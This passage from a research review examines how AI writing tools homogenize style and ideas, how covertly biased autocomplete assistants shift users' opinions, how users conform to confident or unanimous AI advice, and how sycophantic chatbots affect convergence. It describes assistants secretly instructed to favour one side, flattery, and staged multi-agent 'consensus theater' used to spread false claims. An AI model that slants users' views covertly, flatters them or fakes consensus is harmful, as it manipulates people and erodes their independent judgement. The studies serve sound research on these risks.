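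Variety fell in every dataset after ChatGPT's release, but the detailed results support AI as the cause less clearly than that overall pattern does. The only sudden drop was at Patch, where AI use did not predict changes in variety. Few reporters could have been writing with ChatGPT in its first weeks, so that drop probably had another cause. On arXiv, the decline began years before the release. The Reddit result seems to support AI as the cause more clearly, but it is rather fragile because the test used 20 months of history for each series, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data.

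The measure of AI use is also not fully independent of the outcome. The researchers identified AI-written texts with a detector that flags text that language models can easily predict. If people had started writing more conventionally for reasons unrelated to AI, the detector could have flagged more texts as AI-written, and the texts would probably have varied less. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human texts in benchmark tests, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

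Changes in who was posting or in text length could also have contributed, as in the forums that Liu and Shu studied.

The same study includes an experiment that avoids these problems. Sourati and colleagues had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts written before ChatGPT. According to their summary, the variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, so the standard deviation fell by roughly 11% to 29%. There were exceptions, such as a 23% rise in variance when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Nobody could reject the models' changes, so the figures describe what happens when writers accept all of them.

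The polished texts kept most of their meaning. In 87% of cases, the similarity between the original and the polished version was above 0.95. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because texts written independently can also score high. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used OpenAI embeddings, stories written without AI had an average similarity of 0.83 to AI ideas that their writers had never seen.

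Polishing also made software more likely to guess that an author was male, older or a Democrat. The software had been trained to guess authors' characteristics from their original texts, and its ability to tell age groups apart fell almost to chance on the polished versions. Retraining it on polished texts might restore some of that ability.

### Whether ideas converge as well as style

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were more alike, both within an essay and between essays. This matters more for what people think than if only their style had become more alike. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, apparently because of the wording, even when they considered many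 essays together.

The comparison over time has the usual weaknesses, but three controlled experiments also found that using AI had this effect. Sourati's polishing experiment may have had a different result because the AI was used only after the stories were written. Polishing a finished story is unlikely to change its plot much, whereas an applicant who asks for help before writing can also get the topic and the moral from the AI.

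Moon and colleagues found that the trends were strongest among applicants from minority groups, which raises the question of whose ideas and style people are converging on.

### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key. The researchers didn't tell the model to favour any culture, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi and the first festival was always Christmas.

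The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less.

To see which group's writing moved more towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indian and American texts in pairs where only one writer had used AI. AI brought Indian texts closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. The model's Western slant may explain the difference, but so may the Indian participants' greater use of AI text, which made up 53% of their writing compared with 42% of the Americans'.

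In the formula from Nguyen and colleagues, partial use of AI can make a group more varied if aided and unaided texts differ enough. In these mixed pairs, the aided and unaided texts differed less than two unaided texts did, so even partial use reduced the variety between the two countries.

Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With AI, they wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Descriptions of biryani written with AI left out regional recipes and side dishes and mentioned "rich flavors" instead. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries. The leave requests also became more alike, even though they weren't about festivals or food. Software could tell Indian from American writers 82.9% of the time when the requests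 were written without AI, but only 60% of the time when they were written with it.

The main test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as separate observations, although the texts came from 118 people and each one appeared in dozens of pairs. This doesn't affect the estimated size of the convergence, but it makes the result seem far more certain than data from 118 people can justify.

### When originality pays

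People in these experiments had little reason to resist the suggestions. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) suspected that participants who just want to finish will accept the AI's first suggestion, and that people with something at stake would behave differently. In their first experiment, 200 people planned a short story on their own and then wrote it. In their second, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a camera with given features. Half of the participants could chat freely with GPT-5 mini while writing. In addition, half could earn a bonus for being among the most original, and the other half for meeting a standard of technical quality.

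Most people with access to the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up in". People rarely submitted them unchanged, and the first drafts were 43% more alike than the final texts, averaged over seven embedding measures. But in 19 of 28 comparisons, the final texts were still significantly more alike than those of people who wrote alone.

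People recovered a lot of variety under either bonus, so the reward for originality explains only part of the recovery. Among camera pitches written with AI, those written for the originality bonus were more varied than those written for the quality bonus on six of the seven measures. The difference was mostly in the same direction for the stories, but it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that rewarding originality increases variety therefore comes mainly from the camera pitch experiment.

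People offered a bonus for originality kept using the chatbot but copied less from it than people offered a bonus for quality. In the typical pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI under the originality bonus, compared with 87% under the quality bonus. Putting more work into prompts didn't seem to add much variety. Story writers offered the originality bonus spent up to 50% longer on their prompts with no matching gain, so most of the recovery in variety probably came from their own editing.

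Stories by writers who kept little AI text were about as varied as stories written without AI. But Jo and Raghavan didn't assign how much AI text people kept, and someone with an unusual story in mind may keep less of it. Participants with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so practice alone doesn't seem to make people's writing more distinctive.

A language model that scored the pitches for technical quality gave somewhat lower marks to people who were trying to earn the originality bonus. Their pitches were still more varied when Jo and Raghavan compared only pitches with the same score, so lower quality alone doesn't explain the variety.

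The stories also bear on the idea that culture corrects itself. By the time people submitted them, measures based on exact words showed almost no difference between stories written with and without AI. Embedding measures, which also reflect plot and style, still showed a difference, so writers had apparently corrected only the similarities they could see.

### The tool, the task and the order of work

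Some of the sameness in these experiments comes from the task and the incentives rather than from AI. Everyone who wrote a pitch was selling the same camera, and the quality bonus rewarded them for describing its features. When the bonus rewarded originality instead, pitches written without AI also became more varied on three of the seven measures. If the task is narrow and originality isn't rewarded, texts will be fairly uniform whatever tools people have, and AI adds to that uniformity.

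The design of the AI tool also affects how diverse people's ideas are. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people who worked with a model that asked them questions came up with more diverse ideas than people whose model produced a result in one go. The first group's ideas were also more diverse after the conversation than before it. Varying the model's suggestions can also help. For *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a model wrote 300 story plots in the roles of ten different characters. In the version of that paper published in 2026, stories by people who saw these plots were as varied as stories by people who saw none. This differs from Doshi and Hauser's result, and the main change from their study was in the suggestions.

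The order in which people and AI do the work may matter as much as either factor. The persona paper cites a study by Chen and Chan of people writing advertisements. Similarity rose by 60% when AI wrote the text for them and by 32% when it reviewed what they had written. People who write a draft first have already made most of the choices. In the 1950s, Deutsch and Gerard similarly found that people made far fewer errors when they wrote down their own answer before hearing the group's.

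The loss of variety from writing with AI is avoidable, but it seems to be the usual result when people ask an ordinary chatbot for a finished text and have no particular reason to differ from anyone else. That probably describes a great deal of everyday writing.

### What people write and what they think

None of these experiments measured whether the writers' opinions changed. A story about a ghost ship doesn't commit its author to any view. The texts polished in Sourati's study were written before ChatGPT, so the polishing can't have influenced what their authors thought when they wrote them.

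Agarwal's experiment comes closest to measuring preferences, because participants wrote about their favourites. Sushi was the favourite food in three of the 36 Indian essays written with AI and in none of the 24 written without it. Indian participants chose an Indian public figure 44% of the time with AI and 54% of the time without. With so few people, both differences could be due to chance. Even if they aren't, someone who accepts the suggestion "sushi" in a writing task that pays two dollars may still prefer biryani. To find out whether writing with AI changes people's views, researchers have to ask them for their own views afterwards, as they have done in experiments where the writing assistant favours one side of an issue.

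## Do people adopt the opinions that AI presents to them?

People tend to move towards an opinion that AI presents to them, usually modestly on questions of value and more on factual questions they find hard. Researchers have studied this in two main settings. In the first, a writing assistant suggests phrases that favour one side, and the writer may not notice the bias. In the second, one or more AIs state an answer openly, as Asch's accomplices did.

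### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Earlier work had shown that a biased writing assistant can affect reviews of films and restaurants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether it can also change what writers think about a public question. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences replying to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI help. The rest saw a suggestion from GPT-3 whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, and could accept it word by word with the tab key. For half of these writers, hidden instructions told GPT-3 to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

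Independent judges then labelled each sentence. Compared with unaided writers, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but even those who took four to six minutes differed from unaided writers by 0.34 standard deviations, which suggests that people weren't just accepting suggestions to save time.

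In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, but the assistants shifted what people wrote by about 0.5. Because they changed people's writing more than their opinions, AI-assisted text is an unreliable guide to what its author thinks.

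Most writers didn't notice the assistant's slant. When it argued against their own view, 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, but more than half called them balanced and reasonable. When it argued for their view, only 10% noticed a slant. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task because they didn't want them to commit to a view. Instead, they asked people after the task what they had thought before it, and even these recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant people had used.

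### The follow-up experiments

Much of the same team then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, and registered their plans in advance (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). They wanted to know whether the effect held for more contested topics and whether it came from writing or only from reading new arguments.

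In the first experiment in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without AI help. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. A survey then asked participants for their opinion on testing among questions on unrelated topics, which made the study's purpose harder to guess.

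On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant had accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out less favourable to testing than the average participant, so their opinions may have shifted more than the comparison with people who wrote alone shows.

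The second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. This time the researchers had measured everyone's opinion weeks earlier. People who used the assistant moved towards its position, and people who wrote alone did not, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation.

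Across the two experiments, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The weeks-long gap came before the writing task. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions soon after people finished writing and did not measure them again, so the shift may have faded within days, like the preferences that Simon and colleagues studied, or lasted for months, like the changes in conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues found.

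The results show a shift in the average opinion, which doesn't show whether people's opinions became more alike, although Williams-Ceci and colleagues write that attitudes "converged towards the AI's position".

### Why writing might change the writer's mind

New information, such as an Eighth Amendment argument that a writer hadn't thought of, doesn't seem to fully explain the shift in opinions. People who read the AI's arguments in a list changed their opinions less. Jakesch and colleagues also found that their assistants affected people's writing from the first sentence, whereas if the arguments were gradually persuading writers, the effect should have been larger towards the end. The comparison with the list isn't perfect, because people can skim a list but have to deal with a suggestion that appears in the middle of their own sentence.

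Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to find the mechanism, and mentioned three ways in which writing something could lead a person to believe it:

- *Cognitive dissonance*: someone who dislikes standardised tests but has just defended them feels the conflict and reduces it by adjusting her stated opinion.
- *Self-perception*: someone without a firm view reads what he has written and concludes that this must be what he thinks.
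- *Biased scanning*: after ten minutes with arguments for testing, those arguments come to mind more easily than the ones against.

The first two explanations seem to require that people wrote in favour of the AI's position. People who accepted none of its words needn't have done so, though they may have put its ideas into their own words. If they didn't, biased scanning fits their case best, because a person can remember an argument after rejecting the sentence that contained it. Biased scanning would also suggest a short-lived effect, since other arguments should come back to mind once the person no longer sees the assistant's.

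Self-perception theory fits well with Slovic's view that people form many preferences when someone asks for them. On that view, a writer starting a document about fracking may not yet have an opinion for the assistant to change, so the assistant instead supplies some of the material she uses to form one.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. His approach resembles the condition in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment that made people hardest to sway, though Williams-Ceci and colleagues didn't test it.

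### Whether warnings help

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. The researchers had expected the warnings to work, as they sometimes do against misinformation.

Warnings worked somewhat better in another study. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic claim that they believed but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot argued for the economists' view. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the claim fell by 1.20 points among people who received no warning, and by 0.86 among those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party and seen a picture of OpenAI's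 chief executive with a politician from the other party. A blander warning, that language models have biases which their developers try to correct, reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings.

DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, but the real figure may be higher. They chose people who had just endorsed the claim, so some of the 1.20-point change without a warning could be regression to the mean. If that accounted for 0.4 points, the chatbot's own effect would have been 0.8 points, and the warning's 0.34-point reduction would have cut it by about 43%, still leaving most of the effect.

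The warned participants wrote more and argued more, which may be why the warning helped. Warnings may have failed with the writing assistant because people writing an essay have nobody to argue with. They can only ignore the assistant's suggestions, and doing so didn't protect people in the first experiment.

People can also resist an AI's influence more easily when they can check its answer. In Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. They could check the AI's answer by looking carefully at the sample, which isn't possible with an opinion about the death penalty. People were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the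 time. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But in the third experiment, people with the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone, even after a warning.

### Assistants made biased on purpose

The researchers biased all the writing assistants in these experiments. The experiments therefore show that suggested text can shift opinions, but not how much the tools in ordinary email and word processors do so. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to find out what was possible.

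The researchers had difficulty getting GPT-3 to argue consistently for one side. At first they put a single hidden instruction before the writer's text, but when someone argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 began to continue that argument, so they added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such instructions, an assistant may mostly extend whatever opinion the writer has already expressed, which would fit the view that AI reinforces people's existing opinions better than the view that it makes their opinions more alike.

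In the 2023 experiment, 86% of full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side and 8% were balanced, so one side led the other by at least 80 percentage points. If an ordinary assistant favoured one side by 55 to 45, its lead would be 10 points. If influence were proportional to the lead, which is only a guess, the assistant would shift opinion by roughly 0.025 standard deviations instead of 0.2, far too little to detect with 500 people in each group.

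Small shifts in opinion can still matter when many people use the same tool. Naaman points out that changing 20,000 votes in Pennsylvania could decide an American election. An assistant can also be strongly slanted without anyone intending it. For example, the one in Agarwal's experiment always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food. Such slants probably matter most when the writer hasn't yet said anything for the assistant to follow.

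### Following a chatbot that is wrong

When an AI gives its answer openly, people can decide whether to trust it, and many trust it a great deal. In an experiment in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to point out the terrorist among several people. Almost nobody chose person C unaided, but 35% did after learning that an AI had identified C. These participants explained that they trusted AI or believed that it didn't make mistakes.

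Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's judgement as their own instead of using it to help them think. According to Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), their three experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at logic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

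Shaw and Nave gave participants puzzles and let them consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time.

The 80% figure counts only people who opened the chat, who may be the ones who were stuck, so the effect on accuracy is a better guide. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to one solved 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Access to a wrong chatbot therefore reduced correct answers by about a third, and it also made people more confident.

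In the third experiment, half of the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. So people accepted some of the wrong advice simply to save effort on a task where nothing was at stake. But even with the bonus and feedback, they accepted the wrong answer more than half the time.

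Puzzles like these are hard, and it is sensible to rely on a usually competent adviser when unsure, but the line comparisons in Asch's experiment were easy. The closest equivalent with AI is Liel and Zalmanson's *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, which used simple, objective tasks. Across three studies with 1,085 workers, people followed clearly wrong recommendations from an algorithm in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. These rates are below Asch's 36.8%, but the highest is about the same as the average in later replications of his experiment.

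### An AI in place of the majority

Experiments that replaced Asch's accomplices with robots had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) mentions one replication in which people didn't significantly conform to the robots and one in which they did. In another study, children went along with a group of robots, while adults tended to resist.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), from the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, makes the most direct comparison of AI with a human majority. Its 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. A second group joined a video call in which six accomplices also answered aloud, with the participant third from last. The other two groups heard what they believed was an AI, but was actually a hidden assistant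 playing recordings in a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only the AI's answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of moral philosophy. On 12 of the dilemmas, the accomplices or the supposed AI gave answers that most people would reject.

Venerina and colleagues measured conformity with an index on which a lower score means more of it:

| Source of the answers | Index | Spoken answers that differed from written ones |
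|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, while the AI that gave none influenced them much less, by about 0.8 standard deviations. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority. No human majority gave reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI's reasons persuade better than a person's.

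Participants also wrote each answer on an individual form, and the last column shows how often they contradicted what they had said aloud. People in the video call did so on more than half of these answers, which suggests that they were mostly complying in public. People who heard an AI hardly ever did. For the AI without reasons, this may only mean that few people had gone along with it in the first place. But the AI with reasons did sway people, and they nearly always wrote what they had said aloud. In an interview, one participant who heard no reasons explained how the AI differed from a human group: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

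### Several AIs at once

Unanimity mattered a great deal in Asch's experiments and seems to matter with AI too. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people in Japan for *More Isn't Always Better*. In the main study, 260 of them each made 50 predictions about whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. They answered, saw the predictions of one, three or five AIs with short explanations, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for people alone.

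When the AIs disagreed with someone's first answer, this is how often the person switched:

| Prediction | One AI | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, one dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% |

In the last column, people switched to the majority's answer. Much as in Asch's experiments, a single dissenting AI roughly halved the switching, and going from three AIs to five made little difference overall.

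Following a unanimous panel can be rational. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will all be right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. A two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. But Tsuchiya and Baba had trained all the AIs on the same 500 examples, so the AIs' errors were probably related and their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. When the whole panel was wrong, people who had first answered correctly gave up their answer 79% of the time on the income task, 58% on reoffending and 68% on dating. When one AI dissented, these figures fell to 40%, 25% and 35%.

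The number of AI agents seems to affect opinions on social issues differently. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Everyone heard the same arguments, regardless of the number of agents. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions about half a point towards their side on a six-point scale, while people who spoke to a single agent drifted slightly the other way. Five agents didn't shift opinions significantly more than one did.

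Song and colleagues suggest that five agents were pushy enough to provoke *reactance*, where people resist because they feel their freedom to decide is threatened. With about 30 people in each group, the weaker result for five agents could also be due to chance. When the agents agreed with the participant, the five-agent group became more extreme than the three-agent group, but not significantly more than the one-agent group.

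In Lee and Lee's *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 people in the UK and the US discussed a factual claim and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. On the factual claim, people changed their opinion most, and soonest, when all three agents opposed them, and least when one agent opposed them and two supported them. On the question of values, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

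In a third group, one agent opposed the participants at first, and the other two later adopted its view. These participants' confidence kept rising and ended 0.77 standard deviations higher than that of people who faced a lone opponent throughout. Seeing agreement grow slowly may have felt like accumulating evidence. However, some participants thought the agreement looked staged, and others dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men".

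### Informational or normative?

Deutsch and Gerard's reasoning suggested that a machine's influence should be mainly informational, and most of the evidence on single AIs supports this. People say they follow the AI because they think it knows better, and they stand by the answer in private. In the memory experiments of *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI*, people whose memory was poor conformed more to the AI's most likely answers, much as they did with a human source. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* also notes that earlier studies mostly point to informational influence, but adds that researchers had usually tried to create normative influence by making a machine look or behave more like a person, which could change other things as well.

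Liel and Zalmanson (2025) propose an exception in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, the journal version of their study. They think workers may feel normative pressure to follow an algorithm because their workplace has given it legitimacy. Someone who overrides the company's software may have to justify that decision to a manager, so the pressure would ultimately come from people.

The results for several AIs conflict. Song's participants felt more normative influence from five agents than from one, but no more informational influence. The share who reported pressure to agree rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. Some of this pressure came from a host agent, which pointed out that the other agents all agreed. Participants in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than those in the other two groups, and the younger people in that group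 reported more normative influence, so age may explain part of the difference.

The measure of informational influence is also rather imprecise. One of its questions asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and a participant could say yes for either reason.

Tsuchiya and Baba found hints of both kinds. In one of their nine groups, people who felt more pressure from the AIs switched more often, and in two groups, people who thought the AIs were more intelligent did. Three of the 18 tests were therefore significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Average ratings of pressure were also low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. In their comments, some participants treated the panel as a vote, while others felt that they "had to go along".

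The kind of question probably explains some of the conflict. The predictions in Tsuchiya and Baba's study had right answers, so agreement among AIs could count as evidence. Whether self-driving cars should be on the roads is partly a matter of values, and people may have seen five copies of a chatbot agreeing about that as mere repetition. However, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, compared objective and subjective tasks with 354 people and found that the type of task didn't significantly change how much people conformed to AI relative to humans. People who felt socially excluded conformed less to AI but not less to humans, which suggests that the two kinds of conformity have partly different causes.

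### Simulated consensus

Anyone who can run one AI account can run a thousand and use them to make a fringe opinion look popular. Lee and Lee warn of "consensus theater", in which a political or commercial operator stages agreement among AI agents to steer people. They also describe how agents can make a false claim seem credible. One agent introduces the claim with a plausible source, others repeat it, and readers believe it because it seems to come from many places.

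Reports that falsely appear independent can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose a reader starts out undecided about a claim, and each independent report doubles the odds that it is true. One report would bring the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and five would bring them to 32 to 1, or 97%. If one operator wrote all five, they provide no more evidence than a single report, and the reader should be only 67% confident.

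The experiments with several agents support part of this worry. In Song's experiment, three agents shifted people's opinions more than one agent making the same arguments, so the number of agents itself had an effect. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* also cites a study in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when the robot addressed them directly. People who read an online argument between AI accounts are in a similar position.

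There is also evidence that staged agreement can backfire. Some of Lee and Lee's participants suspected that the agents were coordinated when the agents sounded scripted or ignored what participants had said. These participants held on to their original view more firmly. In Song's experiment, people found five agents more oppressive than three, but five did not persuade them any better.

But these participants knew they were talking to AI. Fake accounts pretend to be people, and the participants in Ballot's experiment changed their opinions nearly twice as much when they believed their opponent was human. The human majorities in Franzen and Mader's study also had a large effect on answers to political questions, although those students answered aloud in a room, where a majority is harder to defy than in a comment thread. Song, Lee and Tsuchiya also measured participants' own opinions and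 choices, not what participants thought the public believed. Someone can overestimate how many people support a policy without supporting it herself, and may then keep quiet about her doubts.

Fake accounts are probably most persuasive where nobody contradicts them. A single dissenter greatly reduced conformity both in Asch's classroom experiments and in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels. An operator who controls every other account in a private group can ensure that none of them dissents, but on an open forum any real user can disagree.

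## Does advice from chatbots move people together or apart?

In the experiments on biased assistants, researchers decided which side the AI would take, but an ordinary chatbot often adapts its advice to the user's views, so two people who lean opposite ways can get different advice from the same system. An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann found that such people end up closer together. It is the best test so far of the reinforcement view's prediction that they end up further apart.

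### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of thirty. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, naming a price for two bags of coffee, and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation. Most of the tasks affected what participants earned. The economists reused all but one of the tasks from an earlier study, so they couldn't pick only those likely to give a particular result.

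Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In some tasks they then decided straight away, and in others they first chatted for two and a half to four minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. A ready-made opening message described the task and stated their leaning, and only one in seven people edited it. In some chats, the chatbot was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. Everyone did at least three tasks with no chatbot, three with the ordinary chatbot and three with this more sycophantic version.

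The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument favoured the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised favoured that leaning. With the extra instruction, these figures rose to 59 points and 77%.

Without a chatbot, people who first leaned towards the higher answer ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned towards the lower one. The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's answers by 0.11 and raised the second group's by 0.10, which reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.03 smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Extra sycophancy removed most of the convergence but didn't push the two groups apart.

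Two of the published conversations show how this can happen. In one task, three strangers each decided how much of $3 to put into a shared fund, which the experimenters would increase by a fifth and split equally. One participant who was inclined to contribute little talked to the ordinary chatbot. It expressed sympathy and calculated that they would get back only 40 cents for each dollar they put in, but it also explained that the group as a whole would gain and suggested a moderate amount. The participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same inclination put in nothing after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised their instincts and never mentioned the gain to the group.

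The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though most individual results were too imprecise to mean much. At a lenient statistical threshold, ten tasks showed convergence and only the coffee task showed divergence. With 30 tasks, chance alone would produce one or two such divergences.

The headline figure is probably somewhat too high, because three tasks offered only two options. Someone who had leaned towards one could only stay there or switch completely. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations in their more detailed analysis, but it was still statistically significant.

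The experimenters had also asked 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result if the chatbot turned out to be sycophantic. While 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people apart, only 10% expected it to bring them together at least as much as the experiment found. The survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy just before they made their predictions, which may have made them expect more harm from it. Economists were about as likely to be wrong as computer scientists, and junior researchers about as likely as senior ones.

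### Why a sycophantic chatbot can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann think people extract information from a chatbot's advice and correct for the flattery they expect. Suppose the best answer to a question is 50, and two users guess 70 and 30. The chatbot's advice is the best answer shifted ten points towards each user's guess, so one user hears 60 and the other hears 40. If both know about this shift, they can work out that the best answer is 50. If each then settles halfway between 50 and their own guess, they end at 60 and 40, and the gap between them falls from 40 points to 20.

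If the chatbot becomes more sycophantic and shifts its answer by 20 points, users who still expect a 10-point shift will end at 65 and 35. They converge less, as participants did with the more sycophantic chatbot.

But users who didn't discount the original ten-point slant would also end at 65 and 35, so convergence doesn't prove that anyone is discounting flattery. In this example, these users move apart only if the slant is larger than the distance between their guess and the truth. Ordinary chatbots may be informative enough to outweigh their slant. The user in Batista and Griffiths' model went wrong because every example fitted her guess, whereas here 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning.

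There is fairly good evidence that people learned something. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. People also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts, raised a larger share of opposing arguments or mentioned a number close to the right answer.

On the other 23 tasks, people became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. This is much weaker evidence of learning, because the more sycophantic chatbot gave fewer facts but raised confidence more (0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.12).

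There is less evidence that people discount flattery. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among those who used it less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users have learned to expect sycophancy. But the frequent users also found the conversations much more useful, so they may instead have paid more attention to the advice.

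Several other explanations fit the data less well:

- *Flattery backfires.* If obvious flattery made people suspicious of their own leaning, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less.
- *Praise makes criticism easier to accept.* Opposing arguments had no more effect when the chatbot also gave more supporting ones.
- *Opposing arguments carry more weight because they are new to people.* They had no more influence than supporting arguments did.
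- *The chatbot behaved unusually because it knew it was in a study.* Its slant stayed about the same when the researchers removed the sentence that mentioned the study.

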